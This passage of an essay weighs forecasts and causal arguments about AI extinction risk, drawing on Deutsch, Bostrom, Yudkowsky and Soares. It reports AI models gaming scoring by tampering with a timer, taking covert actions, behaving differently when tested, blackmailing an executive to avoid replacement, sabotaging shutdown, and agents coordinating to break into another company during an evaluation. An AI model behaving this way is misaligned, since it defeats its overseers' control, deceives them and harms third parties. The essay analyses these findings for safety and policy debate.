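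Their conclusion about AI still holds because of another of their arguments. The 300 events would have to be things like floods, coups and bank failures. If a forecaster with a perfect record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe her, because skill at predicting elections doesn't carry over to predicting alien landings. Skill at predicting bank failures might not carry over to predicting extinction either. So the main obstacle is again the missing reference class, and the huge numbers in the thought experiment make the scoring problem look worse than it is.

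### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The questions about AI are the most relevant. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
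| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, since faster progress in general would raise all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

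Progress had surprised forecasters before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a forecasting contest on two of the same benchmarks, and progress was much faster than the forecasters expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that forecasters underestimated progress again in his next contest, and that experts underestimated it even more. In the 2022 tournament, however, the experts came closer, so neither group has been reliably better at predicting AI.

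The participants were too hopeful about the climate, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though not enough to beat the trend rule.

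In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor said that anyone who trusted these estimates at all should trust the forecasting experts over the AI experts, because earlier research had found that forecasting experts were more accurate. But the forecasting experts were less accurate than the AI experts on this tournament's AI questions, which casts some doubt on that advice.

Another result supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their views of existential risk, and the correlations were all close to zero, so someone who wanted to follow the most accurate participants would not have known whether to be more or less worried. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good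 short-term proxies for long-term questions are hard to find.

#### Whether the risk estimates were too low

It is tempting to infer that people who underestimated AI also underestimated the danger. The 2026 panel's conditional forecasts allow a rough check. Consider someone who accepts the median expert's 10 percent for rapid progress and 2 percent for slow, and who ignores anything in between. If she thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, her estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 is

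0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If new benchmark results convince her that the chance of rapid progress is 60 percent, her estimate of the risk rises to 6.8 percent. This big change in her view of AI progress less than doubles her estimate, whereas the estimates of the two groups in the institute's follow-up study differed by a factor of 167. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about what a powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and a score on a mathematics test provides very little information about either.

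### Reasons to suspect inflated numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and they spend their time with others who think the same. In parts of the AI safety community, they say, quoting a high probability of doom has become a sign of commitment. People who worry about existential risk are also more likely to take up forecasting. Election forecasters would discover a shared bias within a few years by comparing their forecasts with results, but forecasters of AI extinction can't check theirs this way.

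These worries are plausible, but a biased group can still be right. AI researchers also have reasons to err in the other direction, since few people like to think their career endangers everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that some forecasters may have reasons to guess too low. They find those reasons less persuasive, and set them aside because the people who want to restrict AI are the ones relying on high estimates.

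A more technical argument against using these estimates concerns incentives. Under the log score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk should therefore report a number from the upper part of her range. Suppose she finds 0.001, 0.1 and 10 percent equally plausible. She should report the mean, 3.4 percent, even though her middle value is 0.1 percent.

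A Bayesian would not call that a bias, since Freitas-Groff also recommended averaging to anyone unsure of a probability. But a minister who reads "3.4 percent" can't tell that the forecaster thinks the risk is most likely far lower. She would learn more from the three numbers, which is a good reason to publish ranges and explanations along with the averages. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to explain their methods, and praise the tournament for doing so. They think policymakers should ignore a survey that only adds up researchers' opinions.

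### Unique events and vague words

The essayist Scott Alexander had already argued that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree. Their objection is about evidence, and they allow that better evidence could answer it in the future. Masrani, by contrast, thinks Popper's argument permanently rules out a theory of humanity's future. Because Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about evidence, examples of sensible probabilities for one-off events, such as party guests or Genghis Khan's thoughts, don't refute it.

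Molly Hickman, who worked on the 2022 tournament and later for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to them more directly. She says that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers have to use words that others interpret in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use such a word when they write about policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the other side of the debate, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI. A reader could take "meaningful" to be 1 percent or 40 percent.

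The reply works less well when readers have no intuitive sense of what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, then head of the American competition regulator, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to argue that experts express vague fears as figures, which officials then turn back into vague fears. But they add that 15 percent is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. This implies a cut-off for optimism near 0.015 percent, and it would have been hard to make the point without a number.

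Hickman's best example is the war in Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34 percent on 15 December, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February, while some newspapers and broadcasters were still saying there would be no war. Russia invaded on 24 February. A government that followed the forecasts would have had useful warning. But these forecasters could draw on Russia's earlier invasion of Ukraine and satellite images of its troops, and their question was answered within three months, whereas forecasters of human extinction from AI have no comparable precedent, visible evidence or early answer.

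She also argues that forecasts show what would change people's minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off America's electricity for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would move to one in a thousand. Those numbers can't all be right. By the probability axioms, the chance of extinction must be at least

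0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

which is one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic claims. To keep the original estimate, the sceptic could not go above one in 10,000 after the attack.

Hickman doesn't seem to have noticed the mistake, but it helps her case. If the sceptic had said "the risk is negligible, though a big cyberattack would worry me", nobody could have spotted the inconsistency. Correcting the inconsistency doesn't give the sceptic's estimate any more support. So numbers can make a person's beliefs easier to criticise, as Hickman says, while giving the public no reason to share them, as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

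She makes a weaker argument when she suggests that people who keep being surprised by AI progress deserve somewhat less trust about its dangers. The tournament's near-zero correlations give little support to this claim.

### What governments should do with the uncertainty

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should address existential risk from AI with policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. They also want officials to respond faster to new evidence, and see a use for forecasts of particular milestones, such as job losses or military spending on AI. They oppose restricting AI development, calling such restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. They left the argument for that claim to later work, including the essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

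Readers soon pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Hickman asked how much they would increase it, and which range of risk estimates the recommended policies have to suit. Another reader thought that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turned out to be high. That seems fair, since anyone who tests policies only against a negligible risk is treating the risk as negligible.

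A calculation shows when the disagreement matters. Suppose a policy would remove a thousandth of the extinction risk from AI this century, and count only the 8 billion people now alive:

| Extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life, if the policy costs $10 billion | Cost per life, if it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (experts in 2022) | 240,000 | $42,000 | $4.2 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters in 2022) | 30,000 | $330,000 | $33 million |
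| One in a million | 8 | $1.25 billion | $125 billion |

The $10 billion policy is worth its cost on either of the tournament's medians by the standards of American safety rules, which allow several million dollars per life. Ministers could adopt it without deciding which group was right. The trillion-dollar policy might be worth its cost on the experts' figure but would not be on the superforecasters'. For a measure that costly, such as halting the development of advanced AI, the eightfold disagreement is decisive, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can resolve it at present. Someone who starts from one in a million would reject both policies, and the tournament's evidence can't prove that person wrong.

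The calculation also requires an estimate of the policy's effect, which the published estimates don't include. A reader of the essay explained why this effect is hard to work out. An asteroid has some chance of hitting Earth if nobody intervenes, but AI has no equivalent baseline risk, because it wouldn't exist without human activity. Companies also try to make their systems do what customers want in order to sell them, so some safety work would happen whatever a government did. Two forecasters who both estimate the risk at 3 percent may be assuming very different amounts of this work, so a policy could be valuable under one forecaster's assumptions and redundant under the other's.

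Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of inconsistency by arguing that the burden of proof falls only on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Many people accept that principle when a risk would harm only the person who takes it. It is less convincing here because a company that trains a dangerous model also endangers everyone else. One reader imagined a spaceship full of giant aliens landing on Earth. Nobody would have the data to calculate the probability of disaster, but most people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until it understood them better.

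The example assumes that the aliens have already landed, and sceptics doubt that anything comparable has happened with AI. Still, it shows that a government can have reason to restrict something before it can defend an estimate of how likely the harm is. The government would then have to justify the restriction by explaining how the harm could happen.

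## Whether a good explanation stands behind the AI estimates

People who fear extinction from AI do have an explanation of how it could happen, and it is older than the surveys. Bostrom set it out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In outline:

1. Someone builds AI systems that plan, persuade and do research much better than people can.
2. Training doesn't reliably give these systems the goals their developers intended.
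3. For most other goals they might have, gaining resources and staying switched on would help.
4. People fail to correct the systems in time.
5. The systems kill everyone, or take control of the future out of human hands for good.

This argument contains no numbers, so an explanationist who rejects every percentage in the surveys still has to say what is wrong with it. By Deutsch's standard, that means asking of each step what would refute it and whether its defenders could adjust it to fit any outcome.

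### Yudkowsky and Soares

The boldest version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in September 2025. They claim that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build a superintelligence, an AI better than humanity at nearly every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. This is a conditional prediction, the kind Popper allowed. They give no date, and they don't reach their conclusion by multiplying probabilities. They compare humanity to a beginner playing chess against the strongest program, where anyone can predict that the program will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

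So complaints about made-up numbers don't affect the book's main argument. The book explains why training goes wrong by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped people leave more descendants, including a taste for sugar, which used to mean energy. People later invented contraceptives and sweeteners with no energy in them. Similarly, AI developers don't write a system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers inside it until its output scores well, and several different goals could produce the same score in training but lead to different behaviour later.

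The analogy is a good reason to expect some mismatch, but not a mismatch of any particular size. Most people still want children and love the ones they have, so the mismatch in humans is only partial. Developers, unlike evolution, can also examine a system's internal workings and retrain it. A critic could accept the whole analogy and still conclude that future systems will flatter their users too much and otherwise do no harm, so the near-certainty that everyone dies needs support from another part of the argument.

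### Very capable systems

Deutsch himself gives the best argument that such systems are possible. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he argues that a universal computer can perform any computation that any physical object can, including a brain. Some possible program must therefore be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to think about anything people can. To reject this conclusion, a sceptic would have to find something in human thought that no computer can reproduce.

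Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that anyone would want one machine to do everything, since specialised machines are more efficient. Deutsch offered his washing machine as a counterexample. Washing machines used to have electronics designed only for that purpose, but general-purpose chips became so cheap that it made more sense to program one.

Nobody has a comparable explanation of when AGI will arrive. In February 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said AGI was five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). By October he expected it within two to three years, as Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worries about losing control of AI, thinks AGI is still several breakthroughs away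 and that enlarging today's language models won't be enough, according to Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*. Deutsch told The Spectator that the field is "nowhere near" AGI.

Predicted dates for AGI are easy to vary, because a forecaster can postpone the date whenever AGI fails to arrive. But Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, so a late arrival wouldn't refute it.

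Deutsch and Pinker also doubt that an AI could improve itself to unlimited power almost overnight. Better hardware requires experiments, and experiments take time however fast the machine thinks. This is a strong objection to a sudden takeover, but the five-step argument doesn't depend on one. A system that surpassed people over ten years would pose the same problem, though people would have more time to notice it.

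### What training produces

By 2025 researchers could test the claim about goals on working systems. That June, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster but tampered with the timer instead. On a broader set of tasks, where o3 couldn't see how the scoring worked, it cheated in fewer than 1 percent of runs. When METR asked o3 about such tricks, it disavowed them. So o3 could apparently identify what its developers wanted, but its training had not made it act on that reliably.

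Apollo Research and OpenAI measured deception more directly in September 2025 by counting "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that mattered to the user. o3 took such actions in 13 percent of test runs, and training designed to prevent them cut the figure to 0.4 percent. This suggests that developers can correct much of what goes wrong. But the training also made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions.

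Two other experiments from 2025 show why that matters. Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Anthropic put its Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it called the situation a test.

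These results change how a follower of Popper should judge the argument. A defender might say that a system behaves well only because someone is watching. Without evidence, that looks like saying Demeter pushes the warmth into the other hemisphere, an excuse that protects the theory from any observation. Popper accepted such additions only when people could test them separately, as astronomers could test whether Neptune existed by looking for it. Researchers have now tested the claim about watched systems and found it true to some extent.

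Defenders would be making excuses again if they let no evidence count against the claim that training misfires. If developers learned to detect when a system recognises a test, and systems that didn't recognise one kept behaving well as they became more capable, that should count against the claim. A defender who then proposed a deeper pretence that no method could detect would make the claim impossible to refute.

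### Resources and the off switch

The argument that most goals favour staying switched on doesn't assume a survival instinct. Suppose a system can bring about ten final outcomes, one of which is its own shutdown, and its goal ranks the ten at random. Shutdown comes top one time in ten. In the other nine cases the system has to stay on to get what it ranks highest. With n outcomes besides shutdown, the chance that its goal favours staying on is

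n / (n + 1)

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in 2021. The mathematics is hard to vary, but it assumes a random goal, and that assumption is easy to change. Developers don't pick goals at random, and the answer depends on how we count outcomes. If we treat the nine outcomes other than shutdown as one, the chance falls from 90 percent to 50. The principle of indifference had the same difficulty with extinction.

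Some goals also give a system a reason to leave the switch alone. Russell and his colleagues showed this in 2017 with a model that works as follows. A machine is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to its owner. The owner knows which, but the machine doesn't. If the machine cares only about the owner's interests, its options are worth

- acting without asking: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5
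- switching itself off: 0
- letting the owner decide: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

So the machine should let its owner decide. It has this incentive only while it is unsure what the owner wants and trusts the owner to choose well. It also has to care about the owner's interests, so a developer can rely on the incentive only if training produces the intended goal.

Experiments on shutdown are harder to interpret than they look. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it had one. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then reran the experiment, telling the models plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the sabotage stopped.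 They concluded that the models were confused about which instruction took priority and had no drive to preserve themselves.

They are probably right, but the argument doesn't depend on such a drive. It predicts that a system will resist shutdown because it can't finish its task otherwise, which fits what o3 did. The rerun does show that a clear instruction was enough to stop o3 from resisting. Palisade later found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance in other models but did not always remove it.

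### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

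This is better evidence than a staged puzzle, because the target was a real company. It supports the claim that training can leave systems pursuing a score in ways their developers never intended. It also fits the claim about resources, since access to another company's computers helped the agents pursue the score. But it isn't evidence of a general tendency to seek power. OpenAI was testing these agents on hacking, so a sceptic can reasonably say that they used a skill they already had on the wrong target.

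The incident is mixed evidence about human correction, because people did regain control, but only after the attack was over. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and on the 20th OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

Pinker told Walker that safety is mostly part of designing something well, as brakes are part of a car. Deutsch agreed as far as present-day AI was concerned. He compared it to driverless cars, where the public argues about how safe they should be and engineers then meet the standard. In this case, OpenAI's standard was that the agents should stay isolated, and its engineers didn't meet it.

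### From lost control to extinction

No experiment or incident tests the last step, in which AI kills everyone. Cheating, deceiving and breaking into a company fall far short of that. People contained one attack, but that doesn't show they could contain a far more capable system.

Writers have suggested many ways an AI might kill people, such as engineered viruses or armies of robots, and a defender can swap one for another without changing the rest of the argument. That is usually a mark of a bad explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it by comparison with chess, where a beginner can predict losing to a much stronger player without being able to predict the winning moves. But chess players start with equal pieces. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, would beat a beginner without his queen, but not with only his king. People start with the power stations, the factories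 and the armies. Nobody has a good explanation of how much better at thinking an AI would have to be to overcome that advantage, or how quickly people would give it up by putting AI in charge of those things.

An AI system that took control from people might still leave them alive. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future to us, and they are endangered but not extinct. Predicting extinction therefore requires a reason to think the system's aims would leave no room for people, in addition to the reasons for expecting it to win. Bostrom argues that a system pursuing a goal without limits would use up everything, including what people need to live. That inference is sound, but the evidence on training doesn't show that systems will have such goals.

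### Deutsch's rival explanation

Deutsch thinks this argument misdescribes a mind that could do such things. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he defines thinking as the creation of explanatory knowledge, and holds that anything that can do it is a person. He considers ordinary AI the opposite, and says that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. In his view, an AGI could play for the most interesting position, invent another game or refuse to play. Nobody could build one by training a program to meet a fixed objective, because an AGI would choose its own goals.

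On this account, AGIs could be very dangerous, but "exactly as humans are". Deutsch's remedy is to give them full rights and membership of an open society. He told Walker that making AGIs perform huge computations for us would be slavery, and that a slave revolt is the most plausible route to an AI catastrophe. So he thinks the control most safety researchers want would help cause the disaster they fear.

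He agrees with them that no one can prove in advance what an AGI won't eventually think, so its developers couldn't guarantee its goals. But unlike them, he expects a free and creative mind to correct its values through criticism, as people in open societies have.

#### Creativity and obedience

Pinker objected that goals are independent of intelligence. He asked why a system couldn't be brilliant at finding new cures without wanting freedom. Deutsch replied that a machine built in 1900 that was unable to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power, so nobody can safely forbid a creative system any idea.

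Pinker accepted that for knowledge but not for goals. Deutsch then said that a creative system has to choose between paths, such as steam and solar power, and must be able to change the values it uses to choose. This shows that its intermediate goals must be flexible, but an engineer can switch from steam to solar power without questioning whether people need electricity. Deutsch may be right that minds can't be creative about means while keeping their ends fixed, but his example doesn't establish it.

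Deutsch's other argument comes from prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years people had creative minds, yet almost nothing changed, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. He infers that creativity restricted to one direction fails when it meets an unexpected problem, and so leads to stagnation rather than to a planet turned into paperclips, Bostrom's example of what a badly chosen goal could produce. But Deutsch also says that these same people "rapidly became the top predator". They could overpower every other large animal even though their creativity was too stifled for them to invent much, which suggests that an AI with similarly restricted creativity might still overpower people.

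#### Equal minds and unequal power

Deutsch argues that AGIs couldn't be as far above people as people are above insects, because a human brain can carry out any thought that an AGI can, given enough time and memory, and technology can supply both. Häggström replies, in the comments under the 2022 blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, that if being a "universal explainer" protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Carlsen. He says the outcome depends on who has the greater military power at the time.

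An anonymous follower of Deutsch objected that Deutsch had never claimed people couldn't be wiped out. That is fair, because the passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* denies only that any mind could have ideas beyond human understanding, and allows for faster thinking and larger memories. But that means it doesn't answer the worry about extinction. The same commenter had quoted another writer's estimate that an AGI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be roughly as good as a thousand people working on a problem. A thousand people who never sleep and all want the same thing could be formidable. Deutsch replies that the same technology will speed up human thought too. It may, but AI companies can add computers this year, and nobody can yet add computing power to a brain.

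Häggström also argues that if aligning an AI by giving it good values is slavery, then so is raising children to behave well. The commenter thought the difference was that alignment denies the machine freedom of thought. Deutsch's position is closer to Häggström's than this disagreement suggests, since Deutsch told Walker that people should adapt their laws, including those on education, to make sure AGIs don't become enemies of civilisation.

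He is optimistic about that because he guesses that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. But children differ from one another, while a company can run thousands of copies of one system, so if one copy goes wrong, many may. In METR's account of the July attack, more than half of the agents joined in. Deutsch argues that an AGI would have a reason not to copy itself, because it would have to share its hardware with the copy. That reason doesn't limit how many copies a company would want to make.

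#### What would refute Deutsch

He would say that those agents weren't people. Velthoven and Marcus (2024) defend that view of current AI in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science and society*. They say it only extends patterns in data, as when a program that has seen dogs mostly on grass treats a green background as a sign of a dog. In their view, it can't create explanations, so more data and computing power won't turn it into an AGI.

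They say that if an AI did produce an explanation, a human user would still have to recognise it as one. This protects their claim too well, because nothing a machine wrote could count against it. By the same reasoning, a physicist whose theory nobody else had yet understood would not have explained anything.

Deutsch's position is easier to prove wrong, because he has said what he would accept as evidence of general intelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said that this would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Hassabis has proposed a test that researchers could run sooner. They would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911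 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Hassabis distinguishes asking the right question from proving mathematical conjectures, which AI can already do.

Even if Deutsch is right about present systems, little about their dangers follows from his theory. The reassurances he offers are moral progress, rights and a share in human culture, and these apply to people. A system that can't choose its own values also can't correct them through criticism. The July agents could plan and cooperate well enough to attack a company, so an AI apparently doesn't have to be a person in Deutsch's sense to pursue a harmful aim competently. Deutsch hasn't explained his claim that only a true AGI could endanger everyone, which is the part of his view that most needs an explanation.

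### Drawing from Bostrom's urn

Deutsch has a more general reason for confidence, which is his claim that every white ball people draw from Bostrom's urn of inventions removes some of the black ones. It is possible to work out how much protection that gives. Suppose the first ball has a 1 percent chance of being black, and each white ball lowers the chance for the next one by a fraction c. The chance of never drawing a black ball is then roughly e^(−0.01/c):

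| Each white ball lowers the danger by | Chance of never drawing a black ball |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2% | 61% |
| 10% | 90% |

These inputs are only illustrations, but they show that people are still almost certain to draw a black ball eventually if knowledge makes them safer too slowly.

Deutsch also says people should draw faster. In this model, drawing faster doesn't change the danger from inventions, which depends on how many balls people draw, not when. It helps against dangers from outside the urn, such as asteroids and natural plagues, because people will know more by the time one arrives. But it is harmful if defences take time to develop. If each invention takes five years to make safe, drawing a new one every year leaves several unsafe ones in use at once.

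Deutsch blames the fall of past civilisations on a lack of knowledge, and he told Walker that none was ever destroyed by creating too much scientific knowledge. But no weapon could threaten a whole civilisation until the twentieth century, so the record would look the same whether or not scientific knowledge could destroy one. By his own standards, Deutsch shouldn't rely on a record without an explanation.

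Deutsch does offer an explanation for why defenders could win, which is that only a few people would work on destroying civilisation, while many could work on countermeasures. This is a good explanation for dangers that defenders can overcome with more people and resources. It would fail for any technology that made attack much easier than defence, and for accidents, where there is no small group of attackers to outnumber. Deutsch himself thinks that people are not doing enough against artificial pandemics. Nobody knows yet whether attack or defence will be easier with advanced AI.

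### Acting on an explanation

Deutsch told Walker that anyone who gives a probability of AI doom between zero and one has already lost the argument. He argued that even one in a million will sound too high for the end of civilisation, and that if this outcome is infinitely bad, no precaution is too expensive. That conclusion follows only if the stakes are infinite. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, a risk of one in a million is too small to justify even the $10 billion policy considered earlier. Deutsch added that it would be much better to talk about "what will happen if somebody makes a computer that does so and so", which is the form the causal argument for AI risk takes.

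Hassabis also argues for caution without giving a probability. In July 2026, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), he wrote that nobody knows what will happen and even the experts disagree, so with so much at stake the sensible strategy is cautious optimism. He thinks people can manage the technical risks if they take enough time, but that the industry isn't taking it. A minister who agreed with all of this would still not know how much time to ask for.

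An explanation helps her more than that, because it shows where to intervene. The July attack is a good reason to isolate agents better during tests and to find out sooner what they are doing. These measures are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, and like the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, they make sense whether or not extinction is possible. Deutsch shouldn't object, since he doesn't think restricting an ordinary AI harms it.

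Russell would go further and require companies to show that a system is safe before they sell it, as with aircraft and nuclear power. Developers would then bear the burden of proof, and no one would first have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. But aviation regulators define "safe" with numbers. They want catastrophic failures of a system in a large airliner to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers can support such figures by testing the parts. An AI regulator would need some other standard, such as evidence that a system behaves the same way when it can't tell it is being tested.

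The explanations are least useful when they recommend opposite actions. If Deutsch is right about some future system, confining it would wrong a person and might provoke a revolt. If Bostrom is right, giving the same system rights, money and freedom would hand it the resources it needs. Deutsch's rule for choosing between explanations doesn't help, because neither has failed criticism. A government could postpone the choice by not allowing anyone to build such a system yet, which is close to the international ban on developing superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares call for.

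A ban would deprive people of whatever cures and wealth the technology might have brought. The causal argument is a reason to consider a ban anyway, because several of its steps have survived tests they could have failed. But a government can't ban every technology whose dangers nobody has refuted, just as the bridge engineers couldn't close every bridge that someone might have sabotaged. It would have to judge that the untested steps, from lost control to extinction, are likely enough to justify giving up those benefits.
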